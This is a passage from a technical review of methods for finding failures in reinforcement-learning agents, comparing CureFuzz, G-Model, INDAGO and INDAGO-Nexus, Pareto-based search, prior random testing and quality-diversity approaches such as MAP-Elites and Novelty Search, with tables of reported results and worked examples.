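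The error also shrinks as the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading signal as a serious drawback of the method, along with the need to initialize the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which also allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus converges. Both papers concern training agents, but fading also affects a fuzzer with a fixed threshold. If typical errors fall from 0.5 to 0.02, a threshold of 0.05 would let in nearly every passing input at the start and hardly any at the end.

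Old seeds may have a related advantage. In the published pseudocode, the fuzzer computes an input's curiosity score when it first runs the input and never updates it. A seed from the first hour would then keep the high score it got from a barely trained predictor, even after the fuzzer had done hundreds of similar runs.

He, Shi and colleagues changed both details in DELTA, a later tool from the same group. DELTA keeps an input if its curiosity score is above the current average of the corpus, so the threshold changes with the scores, and it updates the energy of every seed after each iteration. It also replaces the three-part formula with a weighted sum, but one of the parts is still an unscaled exponential of a difference in reward. A difference of 10 points makes that part about 22,000, so the balance between the parts is still easily upset.

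### Generating inputs instead of mutating them

CureFuzz's closest rival also looks for novelty, but it doesn't use seeds. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to create test inputs. The network is trained to remove noise that has been added to valid inputs. It then creates a new input by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Because the model learns from valid inputs, the inputs it generates tend to be valid too, which helps when the rules for a legal input are hard to write down.

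A plain diffusion model would generate only ordinary situations, so Li and colleagues guide theirs with a reward for novelty. The tester generates inputs, runs the agent on them and rewards the model when a run ends in a state unlike the final states of earlier runs. Further training then makes inputs that lead to such states more likely. This method appears in the literature as G-Model or GMT.

He and colleagues object that G-Model ignores the hundreds of states before the last one. A walker that staggers through an entire course but finishes upright in a normal stride would look unremarkable. But falls differ most visibly in how they end, and G-Model doesn't dilute the last state with 299 others. A more practical disadvantage is that G-Model has to train a large model repeatedly, which leaves less time to run tests.

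### What CureFuzz found

He and colleagues tested the same five systems as Pang and colleagues. They generally spent two hours building the corpus, less for the two fastest simulators, and twelve hours fuzzing. They ran every experiment five times, and the table gives the mean number of failures. Its last column shows the ablation, which is CureFuzz without its curiosity component.

| System | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
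|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52.4 | 185.4 | 85 | 28.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on all five systems, from 46% more on ACAS Xu to more than five times as many on BipedalWalker. It beat G-Model on four of them. CureFuzz's failures also occupied more cells of a grid than MDPFuzz's, though such a count may not be a good measure of variety.

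The curiosity-driven fuzzer also achieved higher coverage, although it never computes coverage. With each variable divided into ten bins, its runs on the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning entered 3.4% of the resulting cells, compared with 1.3% for MDPFuzz, which is built around coverage, and 1.6% for G-Model. It also led clearly on the other systems, except for the imitation-learning driver, where it was about level with G-Model. These results count against MDPFuzz's density model but not necessarily against coverage guidance in general, since a better coverage measure might have done as well as curiosity.

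The walker's coverage figures, 0.42% for CureFuzz and 0.065% for MDPFuzz, are hard to interpret. He and colleagues define them as the share of ground types that the robot encountered, but there are only four types. If the figures are instead shares of all possible courses, 0.42% would be about 4.5 million courses, far too many to test in twelve hours.

In Cooperative Navigation, the exception in the table, G-Model found more than twice as many failures as CureFuzz while covering fewer cells. He and colleagues plotted the starting positions of the colliding agents. G-Model's were concentrated near the edges of the playing field, while CureFuzz's were spread across it. If failures are concentrated in one area, a search that spreads out will spend much of its time elsewhere. G-Model is the better choice here for finding the most failures, but CureFuzz might still be better for learning where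 else the agents collide.

### How much of the gain comes from curiosity

The ablation is the strongest evidence for the curiosity score. Removing the score reduced the number of failures found on every system, by 84% for the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning and by 44% for the walker. Since the ablation compares two versions of one program, its result doesn't depend on whether the comparison with MDPFuzz was fair.

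On four of the systems, CureFuzz without curiosity did worse than MDPFuzz, so curiosity accounts for all of CureFuzz's lead there. On the walker, CureFuzz found nearly three times as many failures as MDPFuzz even without curiosity, so something else in its design, or its speed, explains almost half of the lead.

In the ablation, MDPFuzz found more failures than the version without curiosity on ACAS Xu and on the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, even though it covered slightly fewer cells of the state space with 100 bins per variable. The usual explanation, that novelty leads to coverage and coverage leads to failures, therefore doesn't account for its advantage on these two systems.

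CureFuzz keeps any passing input with a high curiosity score, so removing the score also removes one of the two ways an input can enter the corpus. The version without curiosity can add only inputs with lower rewards than their parents. A fairer comparison, which He and colleagues did not run, would replace the curiosity score with a random number and admit the same share of inputs. If that version found as many failures, the benefit would come from a larger and more varied corpus rather than from what the score measures, and the neural networks would be unnecessary.

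DELTA provides another ablation, though it looks for what He, Shi and colleagues call "optimality bugs" rather than failures. It uses CureFuzz to collect runs of the agent, trains a second agent on them, and then searches for starting states from which the second agent earns more reward. Removing the curiosity term reduced the average number of bugs found in all five environments, for example from 5,450 to 2,963 in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and from 1,739 to 1,465 in Hopper, a one-legged robot. Removing the term that directly targets these bugs, the difference in reward between the two agents, reduced the average more in every environment.

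### The role of speed

CureFuzz takes much less time to choose and evaluate inputs than the version of MDPFuzz that He and colleagues tested. On the walker, it took 0.011 seconds per iteration, against 0.97 for MDPFuzz. On the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, it took 0.008 seconds, against 0.855. Some of the extra failures CureFuzz found may therefore be due to its speed. The paper doesn't report how many inputs each method executed, so failure rates per test can't be compared.

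Speed can't explain much of CureFuzz's advantage on CARLA. In the original experiments by Pang and colleagues, MDPFuzz took about 12 seconds per mutated input on CARLA, nearly all of it spent on simulation. Saving 0.85 seconds per input would allow about 8% more runs, but CureFuzz found 146% more failures. This is the best single piece of evidence that curiosity improves the choice of inputs.

For the walker, the answer depends on how long a run takes. Pang and colleagues needed more than six seconds per input, and at that speed the time saved is again minor. But Kang and colleagues' random runs took only about 0.1 seconds each. At that speed, CureFuzz could complete roughly ten times as many iterations as MDPFuzz in the same time, which is more than enough to explain five times as many failures.

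MDPFuzz's approach is also not inherently slow. Kang and colleagues ran an updated version that executed about 359,000 inputs in twelve hours on the walker, or one every 0.12 seconds including the simulation. The version in CureFuzz's experiments needed eight times as long per input for its calculations alone. CureFuzz's code builds on the original MDPFuzz repository. Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in that repository when they replicated MDPFuzz, so CureFuzz may have some of the same bugs.

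The timings for CureFuzz cover choosing and evaluating inputs but not time in the simulator, so they exclude the extra run for sensitivity. On a fast simulator, that run could take about nine times as long as the rest of CureFuzz's calculations. Kang and colleagues also consider training the predictor a real burden, because it reduces the number of inputs the fuzzer can try.

They also found that CureFuzz often stopped long before the twelve hours were up, which they attribute to strict pruning of the seed corpus. The published pseudocode contains no pruning step. On the walker, however, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and ended every run with 1,000 failures, which suggests that the code removes a seed after its first failure. This would prevent the fuzzer from collecting near-copies of one failure, whatever the curiosity score, but it would also cap the number of failures at the number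 of seeds.

### Comparisons with later experiments

He and colleagues did not include random testing, which is the largest gap in their evidence. Their best result, 658 failures on the walker, looks less impressive given that Kang and colleagues' walker failed on 1.6% of random courses. At that rate, about 41,000 random runs would produce as many failures, which would take a little over an hour at the speed of their simulator. Differences in hardware and in the agent could change the figure considerably, but only very large differences would make random testing uncompetitive.

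Lin and colleagues compared CureFuzz with random testing on four agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repeats.

| Agent | Random testing | CureFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,183 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 614 | 836 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 1,502 | more than 96,000 |
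| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,117 | 4,008 |

CureFuzz was far slower than random testing on Cart Pole and about as fast on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and Humanoid, a simulated robot with arms and legs. Its lead on Mountain Car may be chance, because the wait for a rare event varies so much that 20 repeats give only a rough average. The comparison also favors CureFuzz in one respect, because Lin and colleagues did not count the 2,000 passing random runs it received as preparation. At these agents' failure rates, 2,000 random runs would produce between one and five failures on average.

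G-Model's result on Mountain Car suggests that generated inputs can miss rare failures. Only about 56 in 100,000 random tests failed there, and the search for novel final states seems to have led almost entirely to tests that passed.

More recent results from CureFuzz's own group also show a smaller advantage over MDPFuzz. He, Shi and colleagues used CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and G-Model as baselines in a search for optimality bugs, with five two-hour runs each. CureFuzz had a higher average than MDPFuzz in four of the five environments, such as 815 against 674 in Hopper, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all five. MDPFuzz was ahead in Acrobot, with 3,869 against 2,557. G-Model beat both on the walking robot and the hopping robot. These results don't contradict the earlier failure counts, because they measure suboptimal behavior and not falls, but CureFuzz's five-to-one lead on the walker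 did not carry over to this related task.

Measuring the time to a first failure puts curiosity at a disadvantage, because a novelty score should help most after the fuzzer has found the easy failures. Before the first failure, the score helps little because the predictor has seen few runs and nearly everything counts as new. Random testing is the better starting point for a tester who wants to know quickly whether an agent fails at all. The case for curiosity is stronger in long campaigns on slow simulators such as CARLA, where each run takes so long that a few milliseconds spent choosing it hardly matter.

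## The case for treating failure and diversity as separate objectives

CureFuzz adds terms for low reward, novelty and sensitivity into a single energy value, so which inputs it selects depends on how the tester scales those terms. The alternative is to score each candidate's likelihood of failure and its diversity without adding the two scores.

### One total or a Pareto front

Suppose a tester has four candidate courses for the walker. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to make the robot fall, and another for how much it differs from the courses already selected.

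| Candidate | Failure likelihood | Diversity | Average | Sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.56 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 3.56 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.98 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B dominates D, so the tester has no reason to pick D. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so these three make up the Pareto front.

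A weighted sum gives each candidate the total w × failure likelihood + (1 − w) × diversity, with w between 0 and 1. A's total is 0.1 + 0.8w, C's is 0.9 − 0.8w, and B's is always 0.45. At least one of A and C reaches 0.5 at every weight, so B never comes first. Yet B may be the course the tester wants, because A is probably a near-copy of something already selected and C will probably pass. B loses at every weight because it lies below the straight line between A and C on a plot of the two scores. If B scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and come first for any w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

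CureFuzz adds the exponentials of reward and novelty, which favors extreme scores even more. Even the improved B would then score below A, with 2e^0.55 = 3.47 against A's 3.56. If the tester multiplies every score by 5 before taking exponentials, A gets 92 and the original B only 19. CureFuzz reduces this effect by drawing seeds at random in proportion to their energy. B would have a 24% chance of being drawn next without the multiplication and 9% with it. But D would have 23% and 7%, so the fuzzer would spend nearly as much time on D as on B, even though a Pareto comparison eliminates D.

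Dominance also doesn't depend on units. If the tester measures diversity on a scale of 0 to 20, the front stays the same, whereas a weighted sum changes with the scale. But a front can contain many candidates, so the tester needs another rule to choose among them. C also stays on the front however unlikely it is to cause a failure, as long as no other candidate is more unusual.

### Predicting failures from the training log

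Scoring thousands of candidates for likelihood of failure is practical only if the tester doesn't have to run the agent on each one. INDAGO, the tool Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trains a small neural network on the log of the agent's training, which records the configurations the agent encountered and whether it failed. This surrogate model predicts failure from the configuration alone. A search then alters configurations to raise the predicted probability of failure, and the simulator runs only the best one from each search.

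The earliest failures in the log are of little use because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere. For a parking task, Biagiola and Tonella got the best classifier by discarding the first half of the log. INDAGO's search usually starts from configurations in which an earlier version of the agent failed. At each step, it can compute which input value most influences the prediction and change that value. The search uses either hill climbing, which repeatedly takes the best of several small changes to one configuration, or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a whole population.

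The classifiers were not very accurate. On Parking, 24% of the failures they predicted in held-out data were real, and they identified 17% of the real failures. The figures were 25% and 12% for a simulated self-driving car, and 62% and 48% for Humanoid. But when random testing finds only about one failure in 100 tests, a predictor is very helpful even if only a quarter of the failures it predicts are real. The table gives the number of failures found in 100 tests, averaged over ten runs. "Sampling" means generating many random configurations and running the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

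| Agent | Random | Sampling | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Self-driving car | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because its failures were more varied. They grouped the failing runs by trajectory and computed an entropy, which is 0% if all failures are in one group and 100% if they are spread evenly across groups. For the car, hill climbing reached 87% and the genetic algorithm 13%. When they resumed training on the failing configurations, the agents learned to pass them, which is good evidence that the configurations were solvable.

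A search that starts from old failures may return them almost unchanged. Re-running logged failures produced 31 failures on Parking, more than either search found. Xu and colleagues exclude such replays from their counts. They also re-ran logged configurations with the final agent and found that about three in five of Parking's recorded failures now passed, so INDAGO's classifier is trained partly on outdated labels.

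Their own surrogate, DreamTest, also learns from the step-by-step records in the log. It simulates a whole run inside a learned model of the agent and its environment, then estimates whether that run ends in failure. They scored how well each surrogate ranked Parking configurations, on a scale where a random order would score 0.014 and a perfect order would score 1. DreamTest scored 0.120 and INDAGO's classifier scored 0.061.

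Diversity still matters when failure prediction improves, and may matter more. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm on the car, an average run found 36.8 failures, of which 33 were exact copies of logged ones. The other 3.8 covered an average of 1.1 groups of behavior. Ranking a fresh random pool with the same surrogate gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. They suggest that the accurate surrogate kept the search inside one dense region of failures, while the errors of worse surrogates let it drift out. This is a good argument for making diversity an explicit objective of the search.

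### How INDAGO-Nexus searches

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, add diversity as a second objective. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each candidate configuration by INDAGO's predicted probability of failure and by its distance from an archive of configurations already selected. One version uses the average Euclidean distance to the archive. The other reduces the configurations to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), then measures the distance to the nearest cluster center.

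Each search starts from a population of 50 candidates, seeded with training failures, and runs for up to 50 generations without using the simulator. At the end, the program adds one candidate to the archive and starts the next search. Candidates close to the new entry get lower diversity scores, which steers the next search away from it. The simulator runs the archived configurations after all the searches finish.

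Bartlett and colleagues tried two algorithms for deciding which candidates survive each generation. NSGA-II keeps the Pareto front first, then the front of the remaining candidates, and so on until the population is full. In the example, A, B and C would survive before D. If only part of a front fits, NSGA-II keeps the candidates with the most empty space around them. AGE-MOEA replaces that spacing rule with a score that adapts to the shape of the front.

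INDAGO-Nexus ends a search early if the front has stopped improving, which it judges by whether the front's hypervolume has changed by less than 0.000005 over ten generations. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. If that point is (0, 0), A, B and C together dominate an area of 0.29. Removing B would reduce the area to 0.17, while adding D to the three would leave it at 0.29.

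The program has to pick one candidate from the front. One rule picks the candidate most likely to cause a failure, which would be A. The other picks the knee point, the best trade-off between the objectives. A common definition of the knee is the candidate farthest beyond the line joining the two ends of the front. B lies on the near side of that line, so this rule would not pick it either. Choosing a knee this way is the same as using a weighted sum, with weights set by the slope of the line. The front would then help mainly by keeping candidates like B available for breeding and by saving the tester from choosing weights.

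### What the diversity objective achieved

Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus and INDAGO 50 times each on the three agents. To measure unique failures, they clustered the failing trajectories and counted the clusters that each run reached. The table gives medians for AGE-MOEA with Euclidean distance and knee points. The times appear to be in seconds.

| Agent | Unique failures, Nexus | Unique failures, INDAGO | Time to first failure, Nexus | Time to first failure, INDAGO |
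|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 | 123 | 151 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 96 | 151 |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | 3 | 1,072 | 3,252 |

Parking shows the trade-off most clearly. INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total than INDAGO, 10 against 14.5, but they covered more kinds of behavior. A developer who wants to know what goes wrong would probably prefer the smaller, more varied set. On Humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus had a median of one failure against INDAGO's two, so there was hardly any variety to improve. The gain was largest for the car, but the results varied widely. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the runs) was 6 for INDAGO-Nexus, which was larger than its median.

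The time savings are less convincing. INDAGO's time on Parking had an interquartile range of only 0.03 seconds, although the wait for a first failure normally varies a great deal. This suggests that INDAGO uses up a fixed time budget, as in the original experiments, where each search had 5 or 30 seconds. INDAGO-Nexus can stop as soon as its front stagnates, so the saving may come from this stopping rule, which INDAGO could also adopt. Bartlett and colleagues also ran a few of the car configurations on a considerably faster machine.

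They conclude that selecting knee points gives better diversity than selecting the most likely failure across all three tasks, and that PCA consistently beats Euclidean distance. The first conclusion is clearly right on Parking, where knee points gave about 7 unique failures and selecting the most likely failure gave 3 or 4. Plain INDAGO found 5, more than the most-likely-failure rule, so adding a diversity objective is not enough if the final selection ignores it.

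The pattern reverses for the car. The likeliest-failure rule gave 6 unique failures in every version, while knee points gave 5 or 5.5. The failing configurations from the likeliest-failure rule were also more varied, with entropies of 71% to 75% against 54% to 57%. Combined with Euclidean distance, this rule found 50 failures in total, compared with about 30 for the knee-point versions using PCA. PCA was slightly behind Euclidean distance on the variety of inputs in all four comparisons for the car. On Humanoid, there are no results for PCA with knee points, and the other versions all had a median of one unique failure. The general claims therefore describe the Parking results, and a tester with a new agent would have to try both rules.

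### The choice of baseline

INDAGO looks only for likely failures, so these experiments show that adding a diversity objective helps a search that has none. Bartlett and colleagues did not test a coverage-guided or curiosity-driven fuzzer, so it is unknown from these experiments whether the diversity objective would beat one. They also used INDAGO's genetic algorithm, which finds the most failures, rather than the hill climbing that Biagiola and Tonella recommend for variety. The gain might be smaller against the hill-climbing version.

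Xu and colleagues later compared INDAGO-Nexus with MDPFuzz, though only on Parking. Each method had 50 simulator runs, and the figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | New failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| INDAGO-Nexus | 5.7 |
| INDAGO's surrogate with a genetic algorithm | 5.4 |
| MDPFuzz without coverage guidance | 0.7 |
| MDPFuzz | 0.5 |
| Random testing | 0.5 |

INDAGO-Nexus found about eleven times as many new failures as MDPFuzz, but the failure-only search with the same type of surrogate found nearly as many, so almost all of the advantage comes from the surrogate and the training log. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten surrogate classifiers, the failure-only search found 11.2 new failures. However, they counted new configurations, and INDAGO-Nexus is designed to find new kinds of behavior, so the comparison understates what its diversity objective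 might contribute.

The budget also suits surrogates much better than fuzzers. Mazouni and colleagues gave MDPFuzz 1,000 runs just to build its corpus, so 50 runs hardly test its guidance. A fuzzer doesn't need the training log, which an outside tester may not have. The result is relevant to a developer who has the log and a slow simulator, but it provides little evidence about a twelve-hour campaign on a fast one.

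### Objections to searching for a front

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that a Pareto front is a poor target for finding all the situations in which a system fails. In their example, an automated parking system must keep its distance from a pedestrian, and the two objectives are the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment. The failures, in which the car is both too close and too fast, fill an area in the plane of these two scores, but the Pareto front, made up of the worst combinations, is only a curve. A search that converges on it leaves most of the failing area unexplored.

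They tested this on the parking system and on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each system, they ran a dense grid of inputs to map the failing region, then measured the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure a method had found. Under all three definitions of failure used for each system, NSGA-II covered the failing region no better than random testing. Adding a diversity objective and replacing part of the population narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but random testing still did at least as well.

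The geometric argument doesn't apply directly to INDAGO-Nexus, which takes one candidate from each front and then changes the diversity scores. The experiment with a diversity objective is more worrying because it resembles what INDAGO-Nexus does. However, neither system tested was a reinforcement-learning agent, and the parking tests varied only three numbers. Random testing covers three dimensions easily but does much worse with Humanoid's 47, where Biagiola and Tonella found about one failure per 100 random tests.

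Zolfagharian and colleagues also decided against a Pareto front for their testing tool, STARLA, because they wanted to satisfy each objective and did not need a well-spread set of compromises (*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Their algorithm, MOSA, steers the search toward objectives that no test has yet met and archives every solution that meets at least one. This makes sense if each objective represents a separate kind of fault. It would be less suitable for failure and diversity, because testers aren't looking for unusual runs that pass.

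*FairTest* (2026), which searches for unfair outcomes among cooperating agents, provides some evidence on the other side. In its ablation on a predator-and-prey game, screening candidates by their Pareto front raised both the number of failures and the coverage on the same budget. But both scores in that front help to predict unfairness, and diversity affects selection only through the spacing rule. The ablation also compares the front only with no screening. None of these experiments makes the most direct comparison, between a front and a weighted sum of the same two scores.

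### Estimating how close a run came to failure

Separating the objectives can't help much if the estimate of failure is bad, since the search would then be trading diversity against noise. The methods described so far estimate failure in three ways.

Every run already produces a reward, but in Cart Pole the reward is the same for every passing run. MDPFuzz calculates a seed's sensitivity from rewards, so in Cart Pole the sensitivity is zero unless the perturbed run fails. CureFuzz avoids this problem by comparing final states instead.

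A surrogate needs no runs during the search, but it needs a log with enough failures in it. When Biagiola and Tonella trained more robust agents, only 17 usable failures remained for Parking and 13 for the car. They then trained the surrogate to predict a continuous measure of danger, such as how far the car strayed from the center of the road or how close the robot came to falling, so that near-failures also provided information. Out of 100 tests, this version found 12 failures on Humanoid and 10 with the car, while the pass/fail classifier found 3 on each. On Parking, where they used the length of the run, it did no better than the classifier, perhaps because a long run can simply mean that the car started far from its space.

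Lin and colleagues doubt that reward is a good guide to failures in well-trained agents, and they mapped rewards across the input space to show why. In Lunar Lander, many starting states in the middle of the space earn low rewards but still pass, which draws a reward-guided search away from the failures near the edge. In Humanoid, some failures lie among inputs with high rewards. Mountain Car is the exception, because a band of low rewards surrounds the failures and leads the search to them.

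Prior Random Testing (PRT), the alternative from Lin and colleagues, uses the definition of the task to estimate where failures are likely. A pole is harder to balance if it starts tilted and moving, so the tester can guess that failures lie near the edges of the input space. PRT combines this guess with even spacing, aiming to place each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is 0.2 away from its neighbors, but 1 is 0.3 away from the nearest test, so PRT aims for 1. This spacing tends to favor the edges. If the hardest cases are in the middle, as Lin and colleagues assumed for Mountain Car, PRT rearranges the space so that edge values map to the middle.

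With many input values, finding the emptiest point exactly would take too long. PRT therefore chooses one value at a time, starting with the dimension that has the widest gap. It then considers only the earlier tests that are close in that dimension, and repeats this for the next dimension. It doesn't use rewards, states or the results of earlier runs.

The table compares PRT with two other methods on the four agents that Lin and colleagues used to test CureFuzz, again by the average number of tests before the first failure.

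| Agent | PRT | MDPFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 2,341 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 616 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 96 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,268 | 1,261 |

PRT needed about an eighth as many tests as random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. MDPFuzz beat random testing only on the Mountain Car agent, where reward is informative and the failures lay some way from the center PRT targeted. Even there, PRT took less time than MDPFuzz, 2.2 seconds against 4.7, because it does little computation. MDPFuzz's count of 96 tests also excludes its preparatory runs, as CureFuzz's counts did.

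The Humanoid result is weaker. That agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, or about once every 893 tests on average, so the 1,261 in the table was probably somewhat unlucky. PRT's lead over CureFuzz on Humanoid was also not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues had to switch off MDPFuzz's density model for Humanoid because it took about 553 seconds to analyze one test.

PRT depends on the tester's guess about what is difficult, which was easy to make in these simple tasks. The same guess seems to work for different agents. Lin and colleagues trained three agents with different algorithms for each of the three smaller tasks, and each time found clusters of failures in the expected regions and scattered failures elsewhere. For CARLA, they suggest putting more vehicles on the road, which is sensible, but they don't specify where to put them.

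These results concern only the first failure, and PRT doesn't change its strategy after finding one. Lin and colleagues propose combining PRT with methods that better exploit clusters of failures. A Pareto search would be one candidate, since it could start from PRT's failures when no training log is available.

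## The case for collecting failures by type of behaviour

A Pareto comparison eliminates candidate D because B does better on both scores. But suppose B makes the robot pitch forward and D makes it fall backwards. A tester who wants to know all the ways the robot can fall would keep both courses. Quality-diversity search keeps both because it compares each run only with other runs that show the same type of behaviour.

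Each run gets a quality value and a behavior descriptor. The quality value, f(x), measures how well the run from input x serves the purpose of the search. The descriptor, b(x), is a short list of numbers summarizing what the agent did, such as how far the walker got and how its body was tilted at the end. For every possible descriptor b, the search looks for

x*(b) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x with b(x) = b

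The result is an archive with the best run found for each kind of behavior. Keeping one run per kind makes the archive diverse without trading away quality.

### MAP-Elites: a grid of cells

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. In one example, an engineer wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The archive keeps a tall, heavy robot even if a short, light one is faster. The paper contrasts this with multi-objective search, which is not designed to report the best solution in a region if that solution is neither the best overall nor on the Pareto front.

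When the aim is to test the walker, the solutions are courses, and the best course of each type is the one on which the robot earns the least. MAP-Elites then works as follows:

1. Choose the descriptors and divide the range of each into bins. The combinations of bins form a grid of cells.
2. Draw some random courses, run the agent on each and put each course in the cell that matches its run. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lower reward.
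3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate a copy of its course.
4. Run the agent on the new course and compute its descriptor and reward.
5. Store the new course if its cell is empty or if the course there has a higher reward. Otherwise, discard the new one.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

An example grid has three rows for the body's tilt at the end of the run and two columns for the distance covered. Its numbers are invented, but they account for the 100 points that the walker loses in a fall.

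| Course | Origin | Tilt | Distance | Reward | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Random | Forward | Long | 140, passed | Fills an empty cell |
| Q | Random | Upright | Long | 180, passed | Fills an empty cell |
| R | Random | Upright | Long | 150, passed | Replaces Q |
| S | Mutated from R | Backward | Short | −90, fell | Fills an empty cell |
| T | Mutated from P | Forward | Long | 160, passed | Discarded in favor of P |
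| U | Mutated from S | Forward | Long | 20, fell | Replaces P |
| V | Mutated from U | Backward | Short | −70, fell | Discarded in favor of S |

After seven runs, the grid looks like this:

| | Short distance | Long distance |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | S (fell) | Empty |
| Upright | Empty | R (passed) |
| Forward | Empty | U (fell) |

V is a failure, but the archive already has a backward fall over a short distance, so V is not added. A tester who wants to count all failures has to log them separately.

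U began as a mutation of S, which belongs to a different cell. According to Mouret and Clune, such moves between cells are one reason to search all the cells together instead of searching each one separately. The tester can't create a course specifically to fill an empty cell, because the course's descriptor is unknown until the agent has run. Some cells stay empty because no course can produce that behavior, and others because the search has not found one that does.

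Cells with passing runs also give the tester information that a list of failures leaves out. R has the lowest reward found among upright, long-distance runs, and the robot still passed. If the search had replaced the course in that cell fifty times without causing a fall, the tester would have some reason to think this kind of run is safe, though not proof.

The algorithm has fewer scales to balance than CureFuzz. It only checks which of two rewards is lower, and it chooses each parent from the occupied cells with equal probability. Choosing the descriptors is harder. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors, so the grid has to be small. Two descriptors with 50 bins each give 2,500 cells, while six give almost 16 billion. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) avoid this growth by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, however many descriptors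 there are. This keeps the archive manageable, but with more descriptors each region has to cover a wider range of behaviour.

### Novelty Search: distance to the nearest neighbors

Novelty Search is older than MAP-Elites and ignores quality. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, developed it for problems in which following the objective leads to a dead end. They compare these problems to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling seems the obvious way to get free but you first have to push your fingers together. If a program that evolves walking robots rewards distance, it may settle on robots that fall forward as far as possible. Novelty Search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay up for a while to do something new.

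The algorithm measures the novelty of a run x by the average distance from its descriptor to those of its k nearest neighbors μ₁, …, μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbors can come from the current population or from an archive of earlier runs whose novelty scores were above a threshold when they appeared. The most novel members of the population become the parents of the next generation.

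Suppose the only descriptor is the distance the walker covered, k is 3, and earlier runs covered 40, 41, 42 and 50 meters. In a new run, the walker falls after 43 meters. The three nearest runs are 1, 2 and 3 meters away, so the novelty is 2. In another run, the walker covers 60 meters without falling. The three nearest runs are 10, 18 and 19 meters away, so the novelty is 15.7. With a threshold of 5, Novelty Search would archive the safe run but not the fall. MAP-Elites would archive both if they belonged to different cells. If they shared a cell, it would keep the fall if it had the lower reward.

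Lehman and Stanley found that Novelty Search solved a deceptive maze in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded getting close to the goal. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded distance. Their explanation is that physics limits how many kinds of behaviour are possible, so a search for new ones doesn't go on forever.

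Only part of this argument carries over to testing. It comes from experiments that evolved neural networks that could grow, so the search moved naturally from simple behaviours to more complex ones. In testing, by contrast, a course for the walker always has fifteen values, and the policy never changes. The trained walker also starts out walking well, so Novelty Search may have to work through many harmless variations in its gait before a fall is the only new behaviour left.

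Testing resembles the problems Novelty Search was made for in one way, because a pass/fail result gives the search no obvious objective to follow. Mazouni and colleagues therefore tried an algorithm that doesn't use one.

### Turning the search around

Mazouni and colleagues use quality-diversity search to vary the test input while holding the policy fixed, whereas robotics research usually varies the policy and keeps the task the same. Their descriptor still summarizes what the agent did, so they could reuse existing descriptors designed to distinguish policies. They define quality as low cumulative reward, and after the search they select the archived inputs that made the agent fail.

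Mazouni and colleagues tried this on three tasks. One is Taxi, a grid world in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. The team enlarged its map to 18 by 13 squares so that a tester could not simply list all the possible situations.

| Task | Test input | Behavior descriptor | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Fifteen obstacle values | Average position relative to the goal and average body angle | The body hits the ground |
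| Lunar Lander | Two numbers for the force applied at the start | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first touchdown | The craft crashes or leaves the screen |
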